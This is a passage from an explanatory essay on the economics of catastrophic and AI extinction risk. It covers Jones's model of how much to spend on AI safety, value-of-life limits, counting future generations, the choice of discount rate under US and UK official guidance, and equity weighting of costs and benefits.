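The last row adds a future population only as large as the present one. The rows above it assume that people care only about their own survival.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including 0% to 2% for the initial risk and 0% to 100% for the share of it that spending could remove. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. When he raised the upper limit for initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

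The detailed figures come from the March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025), which has almost the same title, still concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is, and that at least 1% is justified in most of the cases considered. It places the danger within "the next decade or two", while the draft said "the next decade". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still reports an average slightly above 8%, with no spending in about a third of the simulations.

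### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. At x = 0 the curve falls at the rate k × φ × p₀, so the first-order condition implies zero spending if

k × φ × p₀ × βV / u′(y) < 1

Everything after k is what a person would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. Jones puts this amount at 60% of a year's income. He starts from 180 years of consumption, reduces it to about 120 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because he discounts a little, and then takes half of 1% of that. He approximates k by ξ × T, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Spending is therefore worthwhile if ξ × T × 0.6 is above 1. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The best amount to spend would fall to zero if money were a fifth as effective, which would make the product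 0.6, or if the starting risk were 0.1%.

A large stake cannot justify spending by itself, as in Parson's correction of Posner. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend can be zero even when spending lowers the risk, if it lowers the risk too slowly.

The yearly figures also fail a simple check. In the baseline, a person who consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $88,000 in total. In return, the chance of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. After Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, it is worth only about $23,000, so the recommended spending costs nearly four times as much as the benefit is worth.

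The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Income means one year's consumption where the draft values a life at 180 times income, but all ten years' consumption where it calculates what spending achieves. In effect, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the model counts only one year of it as a cost. If income means the same thing throughout, the factor T drops out of the zero-spending test and the baseline product is about 0.3 rather than 3. This makes sense, because a year's GDP would buy half of something worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The best amount to spend in the baseline is then zero, and the table supports spending only in the row with future people, at a few percent of GDP. The mismatch would also inflate the 8.1% average.

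The rough calculation still holds if its result is read as a total of $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption. Spread over a decade, that is about 0.2% of consumption a year, or some $34 billion a year for the United States. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, so Jones can still be right when he tells Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The calculation supports him only if the guess of 0.01 is about right.

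Safety spending can still be worthwhile under the corrected baseline. Jones's curve gives a low estimate of what the first measures a government funds would achieve. It implies that $400 billion, about 1.3% of American GDP, would lower a 1.85% risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect at least 0.1 points from the same amount. Their package also covers dangers other than AI, but a gap of more than ten to one is larger than any plausible disagreement about the value of a life. If some cheap and effective measures exist, the real curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, and the best budget is well above zero but far below 15% of GDP.

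Nobody has measured which curve is right. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts question marks beside the 0.01 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides on the paper. He adds that it is unclear what the investment would be. Officials know what they are buying when they buy a vaccine. Many proposals for safer AI would also change how quickly companies develop it, so an analyst cannot treat safety as a separate purchase that doesn't affect the rest of the economy. The analyst would also have to count the loss from delaying AI's benefits.

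### From small risks to extinction

Even with a reliable curve, the $10 million figure is open to doubt for risks this large. A worker who accepts $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death has not shown what they would accept for a 1-in-10 risk. Nor could anyone pay $10 million out of an ordinary income to avoid certain death, since someone who consumes $56,000 a year spends only about $2.2 million in forty years.

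Paying $100,000 to escape a 1% risk, as in Jones's introductory example, would take more than a year's GDP per person, which people could manage only by spreading the payments out. The same multiplication gives $500,000 or $1 million each for the 5% or 10% risk that the typical AI researcher gave in a survey he cites. In his full model, however, a curvature of 2 makes each further sacrifice more painful, so doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending by less than half.

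An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by valuing the change in risk from a policy rather than the entire risk. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the package reduces risk by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the risks in the studies behind the VSL. It costs each American about $120 a year. The package could still turn out to reduce risk by less than they assume, but their calculation doesn't rely on people paying more money than they have.

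The other assumption is that the cost of eliminating all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each individual life. The economist Judith Chevalier, in *Existential AI risk* (2025), points out that Jones has to assume this, and Lashkari raises the same doubt. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to carry on if the worker dies, so the wage doesn't reflect how much more that person would pay to protect them as well. Most people would presumably pay something for this, which makes the sum too low. Chevalier also allows that the public may regard extinction as less costly than the sum of the separate deaths, and notes that some philosophers do not think extinction is bad at all.

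The VSL also misses some of the harm from catastrophes short of extinction. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people, the survivors would lose relatives, income and perhaps their governments, and a sum that counts only deaths leaves out those losses. The VSL also cannot price the AI catastrophes Lashkari mentions that might kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of political power.

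The manner of death may also matter. EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for nuclear winter and engineered plagues for the same reason. This adjustment seems reasonable but is small compared with the uncertainty about effectiveness.

### What governments have paid before

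Past spending might show what people are really willing to give up. Jones opens with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

The comparison shows what Americans gave up in an emergency, not whether they gave up the right amount. Jones concedes that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal. He had earlier calculated with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% also includes people who died despite the precautions, so comparing it with the 4% doesn't show how many deaths the lost output prevented.

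People who stayed at home during the pandemic were also mainly protecting themselves. Chevalier observes that money spent to prevent extinction protects everyone on Earth, including people in countries that contribute nothing. She therefore prefers asteroid defense as a comparison. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion, on a generous count, to find dangerous asteroids and learn to deflect them. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the risk of an impact that wipes out the American population, a reduction of about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For 340 million people, the spending works out to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

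That estimate depends on her guess about the halving and on treating each dollar as equally effective, but even if it is off by a factor of a few, spending would still be below the usual VSL. Public indifference is an unlikely explanation, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. Chevalier suspects that voters find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on something so improbable, and that governments are tempted to rely on one another. Both problems would be worse for AI, where the probability is much harder to estimate and slowing down means giving up immediate profits.

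The COVID-19 and asteroid examples support opposite conclusions, and neither can establish the right value for extinction. If actual budgets were the standard, any existing level of spending would be justified. Chevalier accepts Jones's central message that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, and treats his figures as a standard that governments have so far failed to meet.

### People who do not yet exist

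All these estimates change if the analyst also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, optimal spending nearly doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He chose one generation to be conservative, but there is no reason in the model to stop at one.

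In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity eventually settled other star systems. He concluded that for a strict utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying that settlement by more than 10 million years. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) is closer to ordinary policy analysis. It estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact, counting future lives among the benefits.

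The argument is that the future could contain a vast number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that a world with more good lives is better, other things being equal. Extinction would therefore be an overwhelming loss, even compared with the deaths of everyone now alive. The argument depends most on the third premise, which many people reject. They think we have strong reasons to make people happy but little or no reason to create additional happy people, and that someone who is never born loses nothing.

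Counting future lives makes every other cost look trivial. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there would be 125 trillion future lives. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 125,000 of them in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $1.25 trillion, three times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, although no one could detect whether the policy had worked.

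Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify too much. A government that followed it consistently might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with a tiny chance of causing extinction. It might also build sealed underground colonies and train the residents to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government and, in Shulman and Thornley's view, would be entitled to do so.

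They also criticize a hybrid approach, for which they cite Matheny, in which an analyst counts future lives in the benefits and then applies the cost-effectiveness thresholds of ordinary policy. Those thresholds reflect what citizens will pay for the safety of people alive today. Extending them to trillions of possible people commits citizens to payments they have never shown they want to make.

This is a persuasive objection to using the argument to set budgets, but it does not refute the ethical premise, since an unpopular view can be correct. Shulman and Thornley recognize this distinction and propose a compromise in which cost-benefit analysis counts future generations to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them. It already counts some other moral concerns this way. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered how much people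 who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people might survive a global disaster.

How much people are willing to pay to prevent human extinction depends on how they are asked. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to assume that future life would be much better than today's. An official who wanted a particular budget could therefore word the question to get an answer closer to it.

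According to Shulman and Thornley, the compromise gives up less safety than it may appear to, because the most effective measures against extinction mostly pass the ordinary test already. Further spending would go to weaker measures, aimed at risks that the first ones had already reduced. This is plausible for AI and pandemics, though it again relies on guesses about what each measure achieves.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the astronomical numbers themselves. As *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains, he starts from a model that discounts the value of each century by the chance that humanity has already died out. Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r and is worth the same amount, v, if people live to see it. Surviving this century then opens up a future worth v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f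 × r, so its value is

f × r × v / r = f × v

In the model, completely eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. That benefit is enormous but finite, and other important goods can compete with it. The model also reverses the usual argument that higher risk strengthens the case for protection, because a higher risk shortens the future that any single act of protection can save.

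Thorstad's result depends on the danger continuing. If the risk is 20% in this century but only 0.1% in each later one, humanity can expect 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, and removing the present danger is worth 200 of them. Anyone who claims that the far future dominates the sum therefore has to argue both that this century is dangerous and that later ones will be very safe.

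## Choosing a discount rate

The rule in the worked example has a net benefit of $100 billion only if a dollar spent in year one counts the same as a dollar's worth of safety in year ten. To discount the later dollar, economists convert an amount X that arrives in t years into its present value, the amount that would be equally good today:

present value = X / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, net of inflation. Because the formula compounds, a small difference in r has a very large effect over long periods. Raising r from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away by about 40%, and that of one a hundred years away by more than 99%.

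### The Ramsey rule

The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, which comes from Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving. It discounts future dollars for two reasons. People may care less about welfare simply because it comes later, which is called pure time preference (ρ). They may also expect to be richer later, so an extra dollar would benefit them less.

Suppose that consumption per person is c today and grows by g a year, so that it reaches c(1 + g)^t in year t. With a curvature of utility of η, the welfare from one more dollar is proportional to c^(−η). Someone twice as rich gets half as much from the dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. A dollar in year t therefore brings (1 + g)^(−ηt) times as much welfare as a dollar today, and pure time preference shrinks that by a further (1 + ρ)^(−t). Setting the product equal to the discount factor gives

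1 / (1 + r)^t = 1 / [(1 + ρ)^t × (1 + g)^(ηt)]

For rates of a few percent, this is very nearly

r = ρ + ηg

The discount rate is impatience (ρ) plus the product of the growth rate of consumption and how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. An analyst who cares equally about every generation sets ρ to zero but may still discount money heavily, because the people who receive it will be better off.

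### Stern's inputs and Nordhaus's

The Stern Review and Nordhaus used the same formula in the 2000s and got very different rates.

| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | about 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern's rate justifies paying up to 53 times as much to prevent the same damage as Nordhaus's does. The difference in ρ explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although much of the argument that followed was about ρ. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ and kept his own η and g, his rate would have been 4.1% and he would have valued the damage at about $18,000, still far below Stern's figure. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about how rich our descendants will be (g) and how much that should matter (η).

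A high η means that a dollar does far more good for a poor person than for a rich one. This is a reason for rich countries to help poor ones, but also a reason for people today not to make sacrifices for descendants who will be several times richer. Someone who wants generous foreign aid and strict climate policy can't justify both by the choice of η alone, unless the danger is bad enough to leave those descendants poorer than we are. In that case g is negative, and a high η makes precaution more valuable.

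### Reading the rate off markets

Nordhaus argues that the inputs should together reproduce the returns that people actually earn on investments. The case has four premises:

1. A dollar spent on precaution is a dollar that someone could have invested.
2. Investments earn the market return, and future people could inherit the proceeds.
3. A precaution that returns less than the market therefore leaves future people with less than they could have had.
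4. A democratic government should trade the present against the future as its citizens do, and their saving and borrowing show how they do it.

Suppose the market return is 5.5% and a measure costing $100,000 would prevent $1 million of damage in a century. If the $100,000 were invested instead, it would grow to about $21 million, so our descendants would be better off with that money even after suffering the damage.

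This argument is strong if somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for a hundred years. No government has set up such a fund, and people who avoid a carbon tax may spend what they save. A catastrophe could also destroy the fund. The fourth premise is weaker still. People who save for retirement are mostly trading their own present against their own future, and the people who would suffer from a disaster in 2126 take no part in today's markets.

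There is also no single market return. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the real yield on long-dated British government bonds at about 2%, while shares are expected to return about five percentage points more. Much of that difference compensates investors for risk rather than for waiting. They demand a higher return from shares because shares do worst in recessions, when people can least afford to lose money.

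Unlike a share, a precaution against disaster is worth most when nearly everything else has failed. Freeman and Groom therefore start from a riskless rate of 2% and add one percentage point for an ordinary public project, giving 3%, but subtract half a point for what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness or protection against the largest terrorist attacks, giving 1.5%. If they are right, even someone who bases discount rates on market returns should not use 5.5% or 7% for this kind of spending. AI safety fits the definition of social insurance less well than vaccines do, because the danger may be greatest in a future where AI has also made people much richer.

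### Deriving the rate from ethics

Stern's side argues that choosing between generations is a moral question, which people's saving habits today cannot settle. It also argues that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, so ρ should be zero apart from a small allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive. The term ηg remains because extra money still matters less to the rich.

Ramsey himself called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), the philosopher John Broome accepts that goods may deserve a discount when later people will have more of them, but argues that an impartial judge would not count well-being for less because it comes later. If well-being is discounted at a ρ of 1.5%, one death today counts as much as about 4 equally bad deaths in a century, 20 in two centuries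 and 1,700 in five.

A common reply is that we owe more to those close to us. That would justify caring more about our children than about strangers in the distant future, but not a constant yearly discount rate, which counts people 400 years away for much less than people 300 years away, though both are equally strangers.

Economists also object on more practical grounds that a near-zero ρ would require people to save absurd amounts. In the simplest growth model, capital earns a fixed return R, and people should choose their saving so that R = ρ + ηg. Consumption then grows at g = (R − ρ)/η, which requires people to reinvest a share (R − ρ)/(ηR) of their income. If R is 4%, Stern's values imply saving 97.5% of income. Partha Dasgupta, another Cambridge economist, used this figure against the Stern Review.

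The best saving rate depends heavily on the model, and falls to 49% with η at 2. If technology also improves by itself and each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before, the best long-run saving rate cannot exceed capital's share of income, roughly 30%. Many countries save nearly that much.

Nordhaus's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce each year's consumption by 0.1%, forever, starting two centuries from now. On Stern's assumptions, the present generation should give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. The figure is so high because Stern's discount rate for welfare (ρ) is only 0.1% a year, so small losses that never end add up to a large total. If ρ is 1.5%, the figure falls to about 0.3%.

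However, raising η has almost the same effect as raising ρ. With Stern's ρ and growth rate but an η of 2, people should give up only about 0.4% of a year's consumption, because those who suffer the loss will be more than ten times richer. The example counts against combining a tiny ρ with a low η, but it does not show that later people matter less.

### What the experts recommend

Economists disagree more about the inputs to the discount rate than about the rate itself. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who study discounting and found a median recommended rate of 2% for riskless benefits, which more than three quarters of them found acceptable. The 2015 working-paper version reported a mean of 2.27%, with individual answers from 0% to 10%. Over 90% of the experts could accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%.

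Most of the experts did not use the Ramsey rule to reach their recommended rates. When the researchers put each expert's own values for ρ, η and g into the formula, the result usually differed from the rate the expert had recommended. Many experts wanted official guidance to address uncertainty, changes in relative prices (as when nature becomes scarcer and so more valuable), and other ethical approaches.

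Philosophers who work on discounting favor much the same rate. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among them for 2%. When they put the respondents' views into an updated version of DICE, the resulting climate policies were in line with the United Nations targets. The sample was only 29 people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, and their reasons varied. One respondent thought it morally acceptable, and sometimes required, to favor people who are nearer and dearer to us.

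These surveys make 2% a reasonable default and make 7% hard to defend for riskless benefits. But experts who agree on a number for different reasons may stop agreeing when circumstances change. If growth slowed to zero, someone who relies on ηg would set the rate near zero, while someone who relies on bond yields would not lower it until yields fell.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

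When the right discount rate is uncertain, an expected-value calculation should average the present values that the candidate rates produce, not the rates themselves, as Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Suppose the right rate for all future years is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. For a loss 100 years away, averaging the two present values gives about nine times the figure obtained by discounting at the average rate of 4%.

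| Years ahead | $1 at 1% | $1 at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.990 | $0.935 | $0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | $0.905 | $0.508 | $0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | $0.742 | $0.131 | $0.437 | 2.8% |
| 100 | $0.370 | $0.001 | $0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $0.137 | $0.000 | $0.068 | 1.4% |

After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the present value is roughly half of what it would be at 1%. The effective rate falls from nearly 4% toward 1%, even though people's time preferences have not changed.

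The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the reasoning seems to work equally well in reverse. If we invest a dollar and average what it grows into, the 7% case dominates. The expected sum after a century is $435, which corresponds to an annual rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. A dollar is worth less in a future where high returns have made people richer, and once the calculation allows for that, both methods give a declining rate.

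The decline also requires lasting uncertainty. If the rate were redrawn at random each year as either 1% or 7%, high and low years would largely cancel out and the effective rate would stay at 3.9%. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations were too small and too brief to lower the rate much. Only the possibility that growth settles into a different long-run pattern had a larger effect, lowering the riskless rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years. Weitzman's argument still holds, but the rate declines much more gradually than in the table.

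### Extinction as a discount

An analyst who cares equally about all generations still has one reason to discount future welfare, which is the chance of extinction included in Thorstad's model. If that chance is h a year, welfare in year t gets a weight of (1 − h)^t, as if h were a rate of pure time preference. Stern's 0.1% rate of pure time preference is based entirely on the chance of extinction, and it implies a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

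Until 2026, the British Treasury added 1 percentage point to its discount rate for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom explain that this also covered individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If it had covered only extinction, it would have implied a 63% chance of extinction within a century.

An analyst can safely treat extinction risk as a fixed discount when assessing a bridge, but not when assessing a policy meant to prevent extinction. Suppose that every year of human life counts equally and the annual extinction hazard, h, is 0.1%, so humanity can expect 1,000 more years. A policy that permanently halved h would raise this to 2,000 years. An analyst who kept the discount rate at 0.1% would value both futures at 1,000 years and report no benefit from the policy.

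The remedy is to count the risk that the policy addresses only in the catastrophe probabilities with and without the policy, p₀ and p₁. Including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice. The rate can still include dangers that the policy doesn't affect.

Pure time preference greatly affects this calculation. If the analyst also discounts welfare by 1% a year, the future is worth 91 years at the original hazard and 95 at the halved one. Permanently halving the risk of extinction then adds 5% to the value of the future instead of doubling it.

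### The worked example again

In the worked example, the rule costs $20 billion at the end of each of the next ten years and removes $300 billion of expected loss from a disaster that would come in year ten. The choice of discount rate has a very different effect if the disaster would instead come in year 100, with the same spending, risk reduction and value of a statistical life.

| Discount rate | Present value of the cost | Benefit ÷ cost, disaster in year 10 | Benefit ÷ cost, disaster in year 100 |
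|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200bn | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.4% (Stern) | $185bn | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| 2% | $180bn | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $151bn | 1.17 | 0.0094 |
| 7% | $140bn | 1.09 | 0.0025 |

Against the disaster in year ten, the rule passes at any rate below about 8.7%, which includes every rate that a government is likely to use. This is why Shulman and Thornley could discount at 7% and still find their package worthwhile. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a decade or two, if at all, should spend their time arguing about its probability and about what safety measures achieve. The discount rate matters much less. (It can even work in the opposite direction when a technology's benefits lie further off than its dangers.)

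For a disaster in year 100, the rule passes a cost-benefit test only if the discount rate is below about 0.4%, so it fails even at Stern's rate. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% reduces the benefit per dollar of cost by a factor of more than 90.

Holding the VSL constant for a century is questionable, though, because richer people pay more for safety. If the VSL rises with income at 2% a year and the discount rate is also 2%, the two cancel, and the ratio is 1.67 whether the disaster comes in year 10 or year 100. At a 5.5% discount rate, the same adjustment raises the year-100 ratio only to 0.07. In general, when the VSL grows as fast as income and η is 1, the ηg term drops out and lives are discounted at ρ alone, so the dispute over pure time preference is about whether later deaths count for less.

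The discount rate also matters for a disaster in the near future if the analyst counts the generations who would have lived afterwards. An endless stream of equal yearly benefits has a present value of 50 times the yearly benefit at a 2% rate, but only about 14 times at 7%. Extinction in year ten would end such a stream, so the size of the loss depends on the rate.

### Official rates in the United States

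In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office told agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption. The 7% rate is an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital and is meant for rules that mainly displace investment. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

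According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 revision lowered the default discount rate to 2%, which the budget office planned to update every three years. The revision also dropped the 7% rate and introduced a schedule of declining rates. According to the National Law Review, the rate would stay at 2.0% for effects up to 2079, then fall gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

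These rates had little time to influence anything. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that they applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, a month before the budget office withdrew them on an order from President Trump. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* notes that experts objected to the order, citing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which governs such guidance. In April 2025, the office's director revoked the 2023 version of the companion manual for federal programs and restored the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

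American agencies are therefore again using rates chosen more than twenty years ago. The 3% rate is within the range most surveyed experts accept. The 7% rate includes a large risk premium, which should lower the rate rather than raise it when agencies evaluate protection against disasters.

### Official rates in Britain

British practice has moved the other way. The Treasury's manual, the Green Book, used market returns until 2003, then adopted the Ramsey rule. With a ρ of 0.5%, an η of 1, growth of 2% and the extra 1% for catastrophic risk, the rule gives 3.5%. According to HM Treasury, this rate fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

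Freeman and Groom recalculated the figure from newer evidence. They lowered assumed growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25, kept ρ at 0.5% and subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes safe savings more valuable. This gives 1.875%. They rounded it to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' guidance, and added one percentage point for the risk of an average project.

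The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the headline rate to 3%, Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the change in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

The practical differences are easiest to see in what each rule would pay today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years:

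| Rule | Value today |
|---|---|
| US, 7% | $1,200 |
| US, 3% | $52,000 |
| US, 2023 revision (withdrawn) | at least $138,000 |
| UK, schedule before the 2026 cut | $51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's schedule, ordinary projects | $78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's schedule, social insurance | $339,000 |

The last two rows use the declining schedules that the review recommends. Its ordinary rate falls to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, while the rate for social insurance starts at 1.5% and falls to 1.0% and then 0.75%. Classifying a project as social insurance multiplies the present value of a benefit a century away by more than four, so departments will have a strong incentive to classify projects this way. The review would require the Treasury's consent for each case.

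Freeman and Groom also want officials to stop testing how results change with the discount rate, because they think a government should have one best view of social welfare. This is sensible for a road bypass, but for a disaster a century away it would hide how much the result depends on the rate. They partly make up for this by asking officials to publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, and to replace the standard schedule with a full welfare analysis for effects more than 125 years away.

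They recommend the same kind of analysis for "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate of the whole economy. A decision to slow or speed up advanced AI could easily have that effect. The growth rate g would then depend on the policy, so an analyst would have to decide which future to assess before choosing a discount rate.

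## Deciding whose costs and benefits count

Under the Ramsey rule, a dollar counts for less if it goes to our richer descendants. Most cost-benefit analyses don't make this adjustment between rich and poor people alive at the same time. They add up everyone's gains and losses in dollars, and a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers.

### Winners who could pay but don't

A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939, if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose a dam would bring farmers $10 million and cost villagers downstream $6 million. The farmers could pay the villagers $7 million and both groups would be better off, so the dam passes even if the farmers pay nothing. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the test measures gains and losses in money or goods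 rather than welfare, so the analyst doesn't have to ask whether a dollar matters more to a villager than to a farmer.

The winners from a policy rarely compensate the losers in practice, according to Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, describe a dilemma from the economist Amartya Sen. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody loses, and the policy needs no special test to justify it. If they don't, some people suffer for the benefit of others, and it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have compensated them.

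The usual defense of the test is that governments adopt many policies, so people who lose from one will gain from others. This is reasonable for roads and drinking water in a country with elections and working courts. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, argues that the test is ethically palatable only where a society has basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability. The defense is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the dead cannot gain from later policies and many of them may have lived in countries that had no part in the decision.

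### Weighting losses by income

Instead of assuming that compensation will happen, an analyst can count a dollar for more when a poor person loses it. The equity weight is

weight = (reference consumption / person's consumption)^η

Here η is the same curvature of utility as in the Ramsey rule. If the reference person consumes $50,000 a year, a dollar lost by someone who consumes $5,000 counts as $10 when η is 1 and $25 when η is 1.4. Setting η to zero gives everyone a weight of one, as the Kaldor-Hicks test does.

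There are two ways to justify the weights. The more modest one is that a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The other is that improving the life of someone who is badly off matters more morally, even if the improvement is no larger. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed this priority view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Someone who accepts both justifications would choose a higher η than someone who accepts only the first.

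Weights greatly increase the social cost of carbon, because most of the harm from warming will fall on people poorer than the median American, whose income is above the 90th percentile for the world. Prest and colleagues put country-level weights into GIVE, one of the models behind EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne. Weighting multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly 8 when η was 1.4, the value in the 2023 revision of Circular A-4. The multiplier was roughly 4 to 10 for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 when η was 2. It hardly depended on pure time preference.

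The total depends on the rate of time preference, ρ. At an η of 1.4, the weighted cost is about $400 a tonne if ρ is 1.5% and more than $1,300 if ρ is 0.1%. Raising η also discounts damage to richer future people more heavily, so in GIVE the cost falls at first as η rises from zero. It then climbs steeply as the added weight on damage in poor countries starts to have a larger effect than the discounting.

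Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009) had already found, in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, that weighted estimates were substantially higher than unweighted ones, and that weighting could even change an estimate's sign. The sign can change if a model shows mild warming bringing large dollar gains to rich, cold countries and smaller dollar losses to poor, hot ones. Anthoff and colleagues also found that using national rather than regional impacts could more than double the estimate, because regional averages hide the poorest countries. National averages likewise hide poor households, so Prest and colleagues think weights below the national level would probably raise their own figures.

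Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol also found that the estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred depending on which region's income they used as the reference. Choosing the reference is much like choosing a currency. Suppose a rule costs an American on $50,000 a year $200 and saves someone on $5,000 a year $10. With an η of 1.4 and the American as the reference, the benefit counts as $251 and the cost as $200. With the poorer person as the reference, the benefit is $10 and the cost is $8, so the rule passes either way. An error arises only if the analyst weights the damages and then compares them with unweighted costs that fall on people whose incomes are far from the reference.

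Inequality also complicates the discount rate. The term ηg is based on the assumption that people will be richer, but *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out that large sections of society are not getting richer even when average income grows. With Stern's ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1.4 and average growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2.9%. For someone whose income never grows, the rate should be 0.1%.

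Valuing deaths raises the same problem in a form more people find offensive. If each country's value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects what its citizens will pay to reduce their risk of death, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Bressler that Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite. Giving every death the same average value raised Bressler's social cost of carbon from $237 to $380. Applying equity weights to deaths could multiply the social cost of carbon by 50.

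### Who uses weights, and why most do not

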